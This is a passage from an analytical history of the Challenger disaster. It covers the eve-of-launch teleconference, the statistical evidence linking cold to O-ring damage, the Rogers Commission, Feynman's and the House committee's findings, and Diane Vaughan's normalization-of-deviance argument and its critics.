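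Mulloy also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said that under a 53°F limit the Shuttle might have to wait until April. He later accepted that he had said something like this, but doubted that anyone outside the room at Kennedy had heard it.

The 53°F limit was hard to defend because it was simply the lowest temperature at which the Shuttle had flown, and that flight had suffered the worst blow-by in a field joint. Thiokol's engineers were using the experience base as a boundary, after a year in which reviewers had used it mostly as a reason to accept damage. McDonald said he could see why Marshall disputed 53°F, but he could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he took to be the lower end of the motor's qualified range. Mulloy answered that the 40°F figure referred to the propellant's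 average temperature, which was still 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine," because so large a mass of fuel would barely cool in a few hours even at 100 below zero.

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but Thiokol kept its line muted for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the Utah room, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked to the head of the table and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly brought out the photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were persuading no one. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

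Four managers (Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins) made the decision without polling the engineers, in what the Commission called a "final management review." They agreed that a primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. The factor of three was right for the erosion on 51-C, but the worst erosion in a field joint had occurred on STS-2, and for that the factor was about two and a half.

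Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At Kennedy, McDonald kept arguing after the call ended and said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the seals a matter for Level III, his own level, which had resolved it. No launch rule covered joint temperature, so in his view there was nothing to waive. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning with its joints at about 31°F.

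### Who had to prove what

Boisjoly told the Commission that the engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, the reverse of a normal readiness review. Lund, who was used to defending Thiokol's readiness to fly, said he realized only days later that he had spent the evening looking for proof that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

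The evidence was so thin that the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof. Nobody had tested a complete joint near 31°F, so engineers could not have proved the launch either safe or dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, told Boisjoly that he could never have proved the seals would fail, because "five of them didn't." Feynman apparently meant the other five field joints on Challenger's boosters.

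Marshall's managers did not accept that they had imposed this burden. Hardy said the questioning was no tougher than in many earlier reviews. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Mason said Hardy's remark had made little difference to him, although he thought it might have affected the engineers more. Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation, since Hardy had promised not to overrule it. But Lund, whose change of position mattered most, said Marshall's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed.

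The reversal was probably less sudden than it felt. Since 1984, reviewers had asked whether each new case of damage gave any reason to abandon the existing justification, and Mulloy asked the same about Thiokol's cold-weather data. Anyone who wanted to stop flying with a known problem needed a new reason, because people who wanted to continue no longer had to make their case from the beginning.

The same thing happened the next morning with another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell was worried that ice on the launch tower might break loose and strike the vehicle. Its vice president of engineering, John Peller, told NASA that damage was unlikely but that he could not prove it wouldn't happen. Rockwell's representatives at Kennedy said they could not assure a safe flight. NASA's managers did not take this as a "no-go," and the countdown continued. The Commission found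 Rockwell's position ambiguous but also criticized NASA for appearing to require proof of danger. It concluded that ice did not cause the accident.

### The flights left out of the comparison

In its final fax, Thiokol conceded that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but described the temperature data as not conclusive. The Presidential Commission traced this judgment partly to a simple mistake. On the night of the teleconference, managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged field joints. The seven flights ranged from 53 to 75°F. The coldest had three affected rings, the warmest had two, and the other five had one each, so a plot of them is roughly U-shaped and shows no clear effect of cold.

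Flights without damage are also evidence, and including them changes the pattern in the data. The table leaves out STS-4 because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect them.

| Calculated joint temperature | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 (51-C, 41-B, 61-C, 41-C) | 0 |
| 66 to 81°F | 3 (STS-2, 41-D, 61-A) | 16 |

The Commission gave the second row as three damaged flights out of 20, which counts STS-4 as undamaged.

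Suppose that temperature made no difference, so that the seven damaged flights were scattered at random among the 23. There are 8,855 ways to choose four flights out of 23, and 35 ways to choose four out of the seven damaged ones. The chance that all four cold flights would be among the damaged ones is therefore

35 / 8,855 ≈ 0.004, or about 1 in 250.

This number overstates the evidence linking cold to damage, though a weaker pattern remains when the flights are counted differently. The dividing line between cold and warm flights was drawn afterward, at the point that best separates damaged flights from undamaged ones. The damage on 41-C was only a sign of heat on one ring. If that flight counts as undamaged, the chance of at least three of the four cold flights being damaged is about 0.04. All four cold flights also came after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure in the field joints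 to 200 psi, which probably increased damage by itself. Among the 15 flights checked at that pressure, six had damage, and the chance that these would include all four cold ones is 15/1,365, or about 0.011.

Temperature was not the only cause of the seal problems. Besides the blow-by on 61-A, nine of the 19 warmer flights had trouble in a nozzle joint. Mulloy was right that warm weather did not protect the seals, but this was no reason to think cold was harmless.

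In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published an analysis that avoided the arbitrary dividing line. Cherry reprints their introduction in *Challenger*. The statisticians used all 23 flights to fit a curve relating the probability of damage to temperature, and found strong evidence that temperature had an effect. They estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, and about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F. The 13 percent figure is much less certain than the finding that temperature mattered, because it requires extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest of those flights.

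Even at a 13 percent risk, the launch would probably have succeeded. Better statistics would have given Lund a strong reason to wait, but not the proof he thought he needed. According to Dalal and his colleagues, the key question was what would have counted as proof that launching was unsafe, and nobody on the call had settled that. But counting the undamaged flights required no advanced methods.

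### The Commission's explanation

President Reagan appointed the Commission, which reported on 6 June 1986. It described the accident as "rooted in history" and found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted increasing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time." It attributed the failure to stop this mainly to the launch schedule, a weak safety organization and managers who did not pass information upward.

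NASA wanted to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, which already strained the system, according to the Presidential Commission, and scheduled 15 for 1986. Astronauts were getting less simulator time, spare parts were short, and some contract workers at Kennedy were working 72-hour weeks. Fatigue contributed to a serious error with liquid oxygen during an attempted launch of 61-C on 6 January. In its recommendations, which NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reproduces, the Commission wrote of "relentless pressure" to increase the flight rate.

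All of this is good evidence that the program was overloaded, but weaker evidence about the night of 27 January. NASA had canceled a launch for crosswinds that day. The Commission wrote only that customer commitments "may occasionally" have obscured engineering concerns. It was more definite about Thiokol, concluding that management reversed itself at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer." Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the seal problem, so the commercial worry was real. But Mason and Lund remembered the final review as an unemotional discussion of engineering facts.

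The Commission called its chapter on safety "The Silent Safety Program" because witnesses had testified for hours without mentioning NASA's safety staff. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and none sat on the Mission Management Team. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency with a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The Commission noted that Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. NASA had also cut safety staff after declaring the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, reasoning that routine flights needed less checking.

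A rule change in 1983 removed another check. Until then, project offices had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to the Shuttle program at Johnson. Afterward, they had to report only problems with hardware that different parts of the Shuttle shared or that connected them. Johnson's safety director had proposed the change to streamline the paperwork. In 1984 and 1985, none of Marshall's monthly problem reports went to the program's managers. This deliberate, signed relaxation of a formal rule made later changes in the working standard harder to see.

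The Commission blamed poor communication on a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems and solve them internally. Rogers asked the four most senior people involved in the launch, including Aldrich and Moore, whether they had known of Thiokol's objections, and all four said no. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. The Commission considered it "highly unlikely" that informed decision-makers would have gone ahead. That may be true, but the officials who said so were speaking after seven people had died, which may have influenced their answers.

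### Feynman's Russian roulette

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman gave his own account of how the standard had slipped. He compared relying on past flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Erosion and blow-by showed that the joint was not working as its designers expected. Unless engineers fully understood why, they could not rule out much worse damage next time.

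A short calculation shows how little the flight record could prove. Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 flights in a row without a loss was

0.99^24 ≈ 0.79.

If the managers' estimate of the risk was right, the probability of twenty-four successful flights in a row was almost exactly 1. It would have been nearly as high if the risk were a thousand times greater. The successes were evidence that the shuttle did not fail as often as, say, one flight in five, but they could not support the managers' figure.

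Roulette is an imperfect comparison because NASA also had tests and calculations, which Feynman addressed too. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, since the design did not allow for cracks. He also found that the formula for predicting erosion fitted its own data poorly, with some measurements at twice the predicted value. Doubling the maximum of 0.090 inches of erosion that NASA had accepted in 1984 gives 0.180 inches, well beyond the 0.125 inches that a ring had survived in tests.

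Feynman found the same slippage in standards for the Shuttle's main engines, which a different contractor built. Originally, a part qualified for a given running time only if two samples had lasted twice as long without failure. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA dropped the factor of two and set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the earliest point at which inspectors had found a crack. Officials then argued that only a broken blade, not a cracked one, should count as a failure. Feynman accepted that this might be safe, since cracks might grow slowly, but he doubted that anyone knew it was.

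Feynman saw no decline in standards for the flight software, though managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests. A separate group tested the software as a skeptical customer would and treated any error as serious. The programmers worked for the same agency, under the same launch schedule, so schedule pressure cannot fully explain the drift. Feynman still considered it a large part of the cause. When engineers could not keep up with the launch rate, he wrote, people altered the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments," so that flights could be certified in time.

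### Where the House committee disagreed

In *Investigation of the Challenger Accident*, published in October 1986, the House Committee on Science and Technology accepted most of the Commission's findings but rejected its emphasis on communication. The committee considered the fundamental problem to be years of poor technical decisions by top people at NASA and its contractors. Information about the joint had reached every level of Shuttle management, yet NASA settled for a 27-month repair program while it kept flying the Shuttle. The committee also complained that NASA's internal system circulated too much information, with too little indication of what was important.

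The two accounts partly explain different things. Senior managers had not heard the temperature argument, so a telephone call to Aldrich or Moore might well have stopped the launch on 28 January. But headquarters had let the flights continue after the August 1985 briefing on the erosion, which supports the House committee's account. Better reporting might have saved Challenger that morning but left the same joint in use, with the risk of failure on a later cold day.

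The committee found that the Flight Readiness Review for Challenger had followed established procedure, but that Reinartz may have violated NASA policy by not reporting the teleconference to headquarters. It also said that NASA had waived its own launch criteria on the morning of the launch without a valid technical reason. It was less critical of Rockwell than the Commission had been, finding that the company had properly conveyed that it could not predict what the ice would do. Later analysis showed that some ice did travel far enough to hit the Shuttle.

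The House Committee also blamed Congress and the White House for demanding a reliable schedule at internationally competitive prices. It admitted that it, too, may have taken each successful flight as a sign that the whole program was sound.

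## 1986 to 1996: Vaughan's case that the rules were followed

The Presidential Commission's report and the press coverage of it persuaded many people that NASA's managers had knowingly taken a risk and broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan believed this too when she began her research in 1986. By the time her book came out ten years later, she had concluded that managers and engineers had followed NASA's rules throughout, and that their conformity had caused the accident.

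### A hypothesis that failed

In December 1985 the organizers of an academic panel asked Vaughan for a paper on secrecy in organizations, and according to Times Higher Education she was still thinking about it when Challenger broke apart the next month. She was also writing a book that compared corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence. She wanted to add a large organization that was not run for profit, and NASA seemed ideal. In 1983 she had published a theory that competition and scarcity push organizations to break rules, their structure gives people the opportunity, and regulators fail to deter them. She expected the Shuttle case to become one more chapter of the book.

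Vaughan counted an act as misconduct only if it broke a rule. The first volume of the Commission's report described violations on the eve of the launch, on two occasions in 1985, and earlier. In the thirteenth month of her research, she picked the three most controversial and checked them against NASA's own procedural documents. All three actions complied with the rules. "My hypothesis went into the trash can," she wrote later. She now wanted to know how people who were following the rules had come to accept damage that the design did not allow, which meant going back to 1977.

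She called the result a historical ethnography. An ethnographer usually lives or works among a group to learn how its members see things. Vaughan tried to learn this about NASA from documents its people had written before the accident, without hindsight. The National Archives held more than 122,000 catalogued pages from NASA. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, a later article by Vaughan, gives a figure of more than 200,000 documents. Government investigators had also recorded 160 interviews, totaling about 9,000 pages, and nearly 60 percent of the people they interviewed never testified before the Commission. Vaughan used the Freedom of Information Act to get the engineers' risk assessments for every Shuttle launch.

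Vaughan went through the decisions in order, worked out who had taken part in each, and compared what they said afterward with what they had written or signed at the time. In earlier work she had sorted interviews by topic, but here that would have separated each remark from the decision it was about. She put off interviewing the five most important NASA managers until 1992, when she knew the record well enough to ask them things the Commission had not. Those first interviews each lasted four to eight hours.

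### What the alleged violations looked like from inside

Feynman had been astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the charts for the booster seals. Vaughan noticed that the Commission had looked only at charts for the boosters. In the archive she found "The Acceptable Risk Process," the 1981 NASA document that explained why the same words appeared all over the Shuttle's paperwork. They meant that engineers had completed the required procedure, so the phrase was not an admission of recklessness. But Feynman's main argument, which had little to do with the wording, was that the erosion proved engineers did not understand the joint. Showing that they had completed the procedure correctly does not answer that argument.

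Her second example was the launch constraint that Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. After watching recordings of the hearings, Vaughan concluded that commissioners took "waive" to mean "ignore." At NASA it meant signing a recorded exception after an extra review. Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident supports her account of how insiders understood the process. Wear, the motor manager, called a launch constraint a significant event and said he had no authority to leave it out of the readiness reviews.

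The procedure was recorded, as Vaughan maintains, but officials could sign off after very little examination. The Commission found that, before the 1983 waiver for the joint, Lunney had approved its reclassification based on written agreement from some offices at Johnson and a telephone conversation with Mulloy. He did not convene the board that controlled the program's requirements, although its representatives signed the paperwork.

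Vaughan's third example was Leon Ray's memo of October 1977. By her account, the Commission reported that Ray had called the booster design "unacceptable," when he had written that making *no change* was unacceptable and had then listed ways to fix the design. She adds that Ray later joined a team that carried out those options. In her view, the Commission had presented an ordinary step in solving a problem as an ignored warning.

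This example is weaker than she makes it sound. The Commission's chapter on the history of the seals quotes Ray's "no change" wording correctly. It does open by stating that NASA's engineers had judged the design unacceptable, but there was other evidence for that. In the January 1979 memo that Ray drafted and Miller signed, they called Thiokol's position on the adequacy of the design "completely unacceptable." By 1980 the joint had larger O-rings and thicker shims, but not the redesigned tang that Ray considered the best long-term solution. His work on the team could mean that he was satisfied, or that he was making the best of a decision that had gone against him, which is how his colleague Ben Powers remembered it.

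Vaughan reads Boisjoly's 1985 warning of a "catastrophe" similarly. The word was an official label for the worst class of failure, which NASA applied to hundreds of parts, and she argues that constant use had stripped it of emotional force. People who wanted to convey real alarm spoke of "a bad day." She is probably right that managers skimmed past the word. But in the same memo Boisjoly also wrote, in ordinary language, of his "honest and very real fear."

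She had a better case about the choice of witnesses. The Commission had three months, so its members relied on investigators' briefings and searched the documents by keyword. Of the 15 working engineers in the teleconference, only the seven who opposed the launch testified in public. Some of the others had favored launching, and Vaughan adds in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), an article for wildland firefighters, that all but two of the engineers thought Thiokol's analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade managers. Boisjoly remembered that no engineer spoke up for launching, but he was describing Thiokol's private discussion in Utah, so the two accounts are compatible. The familiar picture of engineers on one side and managers on the other is still too simple.

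### The five steps, applied to flight 41-B

When Vaughan put the booster decisions in order, she found that the same five-step sequence repeated. The damage to flight 41-B in 1984 is a good example because the Commission published much of the paperwork.

| Step | What happened after 41-B |
|---|---|
| 1. A signal of potential danger | Crews taking the boosters apart found heat damage to primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint |
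| 2. An official act acknowledging the danger | Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall gave the problem a tracking number |
| 3. A review of the evidence | Thiokol argued that a damaged ring would still seal, and Marshall's engineers questioned its data |
| 4. An official act accepting the risk | Marshall recorded on 8 March that the erosion did not constrain future launches, and headquarters agreed on 30 March |
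| 5. A launch | Flight 41-C lifted off on 6 April |

Flight 41-C returned with an eroded O-ring in a nozzle joint and signs of heat on an O-ring in a field joint. Reviewers now had a figure for tolerable erosion, which they had lacked two months earlier. In Vaughan's account, the first acceptance set a numerical standard, and the successful flight that followed made it a precedent. At each review, people compared the new damage with the result of the previous review, so they could apply the standard conscientiously and still move far from the design.

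The fourth step could go ahead even if the third had settled nothing. Thiokol supported its case with new measurements suggesting that the secondary ring would stay in place. Ray disputed the numbers, and Marshall assigned him to reach agreement with Boisjoly. The two organizations eventually sent their long-running argument over how far the joint opened to a "referee" for testing, and the tests were still unfinished when Challenger was lost. Miller warned that missing putty could let gas burn through both rings, and called the leak check's possible effect on the putty an urgent concern. Everyone had followed the procedure, but it allowed NASA to accept a risk while its own specialists were still disputing one of the measurements used to justify it.

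The five steps describe 1984 and 1985 well, but they fit the first erosion, on STS-2 in 1981, much less well. Vaughan calls the first acceptance the critical one, and a manager told her that it was like losing your virginity: "You can't go back." But Marshall never logged the STS-2 damage, and the next flight's reviews did not cover it. It is therefore hard to find any official acknowledgment of the damage, or any official acceptance of it beyond the general certificate that the Shuttle was ready. The drift had probably begun with something closer to an oversight.

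### How the belief in safety formed

Vaughan explained this history with three mechanisms. The first, which she called the *production of culture*, accounts for how acceptance grew. Her *Rational Choice* article treats culture as a set of solutions that people work out for shared problems, then remember and pass on. The engineers and managers who worked on the boosters had to declare every component an acceptable risk before a launch, so they regularly had to turn uncertain findings into definite answers. After enough of these answers, they shared a belief that the joint was safe, and this belief shaped how they saw the next piece of damage.

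Vaughan was surprised by how much the engineers who argued against launching Challenger had supported earlier flights. They had themselves prepared the charts that justified those flights, and even in 1985, when they were worried, they kept formally recommending flying.

Vaughan also asked why the damage had not alarmed engineers sooner. Hardly any mission returned without some anomaly, because the Shuttle was a new design and NASA reused much of it, so a problem was not in itself a sign of danger. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, she sorts the warnings from the seals into three kinds. A *mixed signal* was damage followed by flights without any. Engineers might trace the damage to something as small as a piece of lint, correct it, and see several good flights, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis. A *weak signal* was one that people found hard to interpret or did not expect to see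 again. The damage to 51-C in January 1985 came after three nights at about 20°F, which seemed unlikely to recur in Florida. Boisjoly told her there had been "no scramble to get temperature data." A *routine signal* was damage so frequent that it became reassuring. By mid-1985 engineers expected the leak check to cause erosion, so they took erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

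The flight record supports Vaughan's claim of mixed signals in the early years. After STS-2, the next six flights whose boosters could be inspected had no field-joint damage. But Vaughan also writes in her *Rational Choice* article that most launches had no booster anomalies and that those that occurred seemed random. The Commission's table of flights supports this only up to the end of 1983. It shows some erosion, gas leakage or heating of a seal on two of the eight inspected flights before 41-B and on 12 of the 15 from 41-B to 61-C, an increase that anyone who counted the flights would have seen.

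Vaughan's account of routine signals has a bigger problem. She writes that erosion in 1985 was occurring exactly as engineers had predicted, but the ring that failed on 51-B had eroded far more than that. Mulloy told the Commission that the erosion of the secondary ring was "a new and significant event" that his team "certainly did not understand." Within about a week of the discovery, Marshall had an explanation and was telling headquarters the problem was closed. People recognized a strong signal and normalized it anyway, which is more troubling than failing to notice a weak one.

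### Why they kept going, and why nobody stopped them

The second mechanism, the *culture of production*, explains why people kept choosing to fly. Vaughan at first assumed that managers cared about cost and schedule while engineers cared about safety. A NASA manager pointed out that both groups were engineers by training and thought alike. Drawing on research into the profession, she argued that engineers learn to expect deadlines, tight budgets and orders from above, and to look for a solution that is good enough. Compromising between safety and schedule was part of their job, so nobody had to bully them into it.

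NASA's finances strengthened the habit. The agency had won approval for the Shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, and keeping that promise required frequent flights. One manager of the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said, and this had no serious economic consequences. He seems to have said it without embarrassment, and it's some of the best evidence in her research. Financial pressure made the parachutes seem more urgent than the joints, although nobody had decided that parachutes mattered more than the crew.

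NASA also had what Vaughan calls its original technical culture, inherited from the Apollo program, which required engineers to support any argument with numbers. This requirement probably protected Apollo. On the Shuttle, it meant that engineers could not interrupt the schedule for more tests while the existing numbers supported flying, and a hunch did not count as a reason to stop. On the night of the teleconference, Boisjoly could not meet the requirement because he could not quantify his concern, and the organization had been slow to pay for the tests whose results it now required. In his own account, published by the Online Ethics Center, he told the participants that he had been trying to get more data since October, and Thiokol's general manager gave him "a scolding look" for saying so.

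Vaughan's third mechanism, *structural secrecy*, is meant to explain why nobody intervened. She meant that the way an organization divides its work can hide how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. At the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review, engineers might argue all day over thick packets of charts. By the time the same subject reached headquarters, Vaughan found, it took up two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts had disappeared. Outside safety reviewers visited only occasionally and depended on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious. If the engineers thought the joint was an acceptable risk, the reviewers had little reason to look at it.

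Officials' statements to the Commission fit this explanation. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about." Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known the secondary ring was unreliable. But officials at headquarters saw most of the erosion history in August 1985 and let flights continue, so structural secrecy better explains the years before that briefing than the five months after it.

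Vaughan did not see that the same three mechanisms could explain the teleconference until she was writing the final reconstruction, when she put all 34 participants' accounts together for the first time. The participants had been spread over three sites and had never met as a group afterward to compare their memories. Several learned from her manuscript what had happened in the other rooms.

### The duty to tell Level II

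In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan writes that from 1977 to the eve of the launch, NASA's managers "abided by every NASA launch decision rule." The Commission had found otherwise. It reported that Marshall had not told Level II about the 1985 launch constraint, although NASA's rules required it to. It also reported that Aldrich at Level II and Moore at Level I did not know about the constraint or the six waivers when they reviewed Challenger's last flight.

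In her 2004 article, Vaughan explains why waiving a constraint was legitimate, but she does not discuss the duty to report it. She comes closest when replying to the broader charge that middle managers suppressed information, where she argues that everyone knew about the recurring damage and that what mattered was how they interpreted it. This is a fair point against the idea of a cover-up, since Marshall had told headquarters about the failed ring on 51-B, but it does not show that Marshall obeyed the reporting rule. The failure to report the constraint also weakens her defense of the waivers. She describes a constraint as a device for guaranteeing an extra review, and people at the upper levels could not give extra attention to a constraint they had never heard of.

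A 1983 rule change freed project offices from reporting most of their own hardware problems to Johnson. This seems a weak defense of Marshall, because the Commission treated the duty to report launch constraints as still in force in 1985, and Marshall's managers do not seem to have claimed that it had lapsed.

Whether Mulloy had adequate grounds for the waivers is harder to settle. If a problem had not been fixed, Marshall's 1980 instruction called for good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy instead asked whether the latest damage was within past experience, which is a much easier test to pass. In his favor, erosion of a secondary ring triggered the constraint, and the Commission's table shows no further damage to a secondary ring on the next six flights. But if the problem was erosion of primary rings in nozzle joints, it kept occurring, as everyone expected.

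Most of the actions that shocked the Commission followed NASA's procedures, but at least one reporting rule was apparently broken, so the evidence does not fully support the claim that no rules were violated. A missed report does not prove misconduct, because a busy office can neglect a form for innocent reasons.

In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Peter Meiksins (1997) found the book mostly persuasive but objected that Vaughan too often answers the charge of wrongdoing by insisting that people followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven." People can use a rule to do something they know is wrong. Vaughan accepts that normalization of deviance can make misconduct easier in other organizations, and Meiksins asked why it could not have done so at NASA. He also thought she had seen relatively little of what went on inside Thiokol. Its engineers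 took the very unusual step of advising against launching, and they did so without firm data as soon as NASA asked. This suggested to him that they might have been more worried all along than the official documents indicate. The memos that Boisjoly and Ebeling wrote in 1985 also suggest this.

### Choice and power

Before publication, Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed at NASA and its contractors. They corrected facts, and some were shocked to learn what had happened on the night of the teleconference. Only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had argued against the launch harder than almost anyone, and he was angry at an explanation that seemed to treat the decision as already determined by history and culture.

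Robert Allinson, who had written a book on management ethics and disasters, made the same complaint far more harshly. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), he quoted Vaughan's statement that the participants' behavior was "scripted in advance" and her view that they were unlikely to have decided otherwise. He asked how anyone could be responsible if that were true. He pointed out that she had also described top officials deliberately weakening NASA's safety system, and he did not see how she could call the outcome a mistake. He thought managers who wanted to launch had to show it was safe, whatever the local customs. He was willing to grant that they had no formal duty to tell their superiors about the teleconference, but he thought the emergency called for breaking the rule.

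Allinson overstates parts of his case. He writes that the engineers voted unanimously against launching, but Thiokol's managers never polled them. He also treats "unlikely to have been otherwise" as if it meant "inevitable." In her *Rational Choice* article, Vaughan says only that social circumstances narrow people's options and shape their preferences. She also admits that a short summary of her research leaves out the arguments and unsettled disputes, and says these can coexist with shared assumptions. Her theory can explain why a group was likely to approve a launch without predicting what each member would do.

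Still, "scripted" was a poor word. Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing until they saw it was useless, and McDonald went on objecting at Kennedy after the call ended. All three had worked for years in the culture Vaughan describes, but so had Lund, who changed his position. Vaughan's mechanisms explain why the objectors had so little to support their case, but not why some people in the same culture resisted and others gave in. Boisjoly was right to want that difference in the story, since any judgment about responsibility depends on it.

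Another objection is that talk of culture distracts from power. In *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (2013), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker and the anthropologist James Nyce argue that safety research has mostly avoided the subject of power. They quote the sociologist Susan Silbey, who wrote that explaining disasters by culture "obscures the different interests and power relations" in an organization. They cite Vaughan as one of those who recognize that power affects how people assign causes after an accident, but their criticism still applies to one part of her account. If Marshall and Thiokol shared a culture of production, that culture cannot explain why Thiokol was the one to back down, though NASA's position as the customer can. Meiksins made a similar suggestion, noting that Thiokol expressed its concerns only after NASA asked and that NASA reacted aggressively.

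Vaughan has a good reply about power at the top. She traced the pressure on the boosters to budget decisions by Congress and the White House and to the promises of NASA's leaders, and she complained that blaming middle managers let these people escape attention. Dekker and Nyce quote a related 1984 argument by the sociologist Charles Perrow that investigators who blame operators leave the system as it is, because blaming the design or the management would cost far more. Vaughan wrote less about the astronauts, who had the most at stake but no part in deciding what was acceptable. Allinson considered the failure to tell them about the O-rings unconscionable. Proof that engineers and managers had honestly agreed on the risk would not answer his objection, because none of them would be on board.

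### An honest mistake or a convenient belief

Vaughan framed the dispute as mistake against misconduct, and the evidence supports her against the crudest version of misconduct, in which managers believed the launch was likely to kill people and went ahead. Her best argument is that they had an easy alternative, because Challenger could also have launched that afternoon, when forecasters expected between 40 and 50°F. A manager who feared the cold had every reason to wait a few hours. NASA was also used to delays. It had postponed this launch three times and the previous mission seven times, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once caused a two-month delay, according to Vaughan.

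The same fact makes it hard to excuse the managers completely, because little would have been lost by waiting, so even a moderate doubt should have been enough to delay the launch. People may also fall between calculated wrongdoing and honest error, sincerely believing something because it suits them. In this kind of motivated acceptance, nobody lies or knowingly breaks a rule, but people look harder for faults in bad news than in good, and they will pass most tests for honesty. Aldrich remembered members of the Mission Management Team feeling frustrated by repeated delays, and "almost foolish" about a countdown that predictable bad weather had stopped on 10 January. He also insisted that critical press coverage could never have goaded NASA into a decision. He may well have been right that nobody consciously gave in to the press, but frustration can affect how carefully people listen without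 their noticing.

Testimony is therefore weak evidence on this question. The approval Vaughan's interviewees gave her manuscript is also weak evidence, because most of them had reason to welcome a book that cleared them of wrongdoing. Boisjoly's reaction is stronger evidence. He had nothing to gain from protecting the managers, and although he disputed the role she gave to individual choice, he did not contest her account of what had happened.

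It would be more useful to ask whether people applied the same standard to evidence on both sides, and the booster record suggests they did not. In 1985, a calculation that had badly underestimated the damage to one joint was still accepted as grounds for flying with another, while Thiokol's measurements of cold rubber did not lead to a temperature limit. By the time the presentations reached headquarters, they no longer included the temperature finding or the size of the failed prediction. Structural secrecy explains why the presentations got shorter, but it does not by itself explain why the alarming details were left out. However, a presenter who honestly believed that the joint was safe would naturally keep whatever supported that conclusion.

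It could help to compare the O-rings with other Shuttle hardware. Vaughan had the risk assessments for the whole Shuttle, including parts that would have been cheap to fix or would have caused little delay. If engineers accepted damage to those parts just as readily, the trouble was probably in their methods. If they were strict about those parts but lenient about ones that would have grounded the Shuttle, that would suggest motivated acceptance. The manager who worried more about parachutes than O-rings is some evidence of motivated acceptance, but a single remark cannot establish it. Private notes from before the accident, especially from Thiokol, would also help if they showed people doubting what they had just certified.

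Vaughan argued that if the causes lay in NASA's budget, structure and habits of judgment, replacing the people involved would not prevent another accident, because their successors would face the same pressures. That prediction would not follow from a theory that blamed a few bad managers. Vaughan ended the 1996 book by observing that NASA was short of money again and that few of the senior officials who had lived through Challenger were still there.

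## 1986 to 2003: how the same pattern returned before the loss of Columbia

NASA took 32 months to fly again after Challenger. It redesigned the booster joint, moved control of the Shuttle program from Johnson to headquarters and set up a headquarters safety office. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), that office never received the direct authority over safety that the Presidential Commission had recommended. Each center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director. NASA also stopped calling the Shuttle "operational" in the way an airliner is.

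The Shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. This was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as working engineers had told Feynman, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row was

0.99^87 ≈ 0.42.

In September 2001 a senior NASA official told the Senate that the agency had cut the Shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The flight record was weak evidence of such an improvement. The Shuttle flew 87 missions without a loss between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The chance of that record would have been about 0.84 if the risk of loss was 1 in 500 per flight, and about 0.42 if it was 1 in 100.

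### How the reforms wore away

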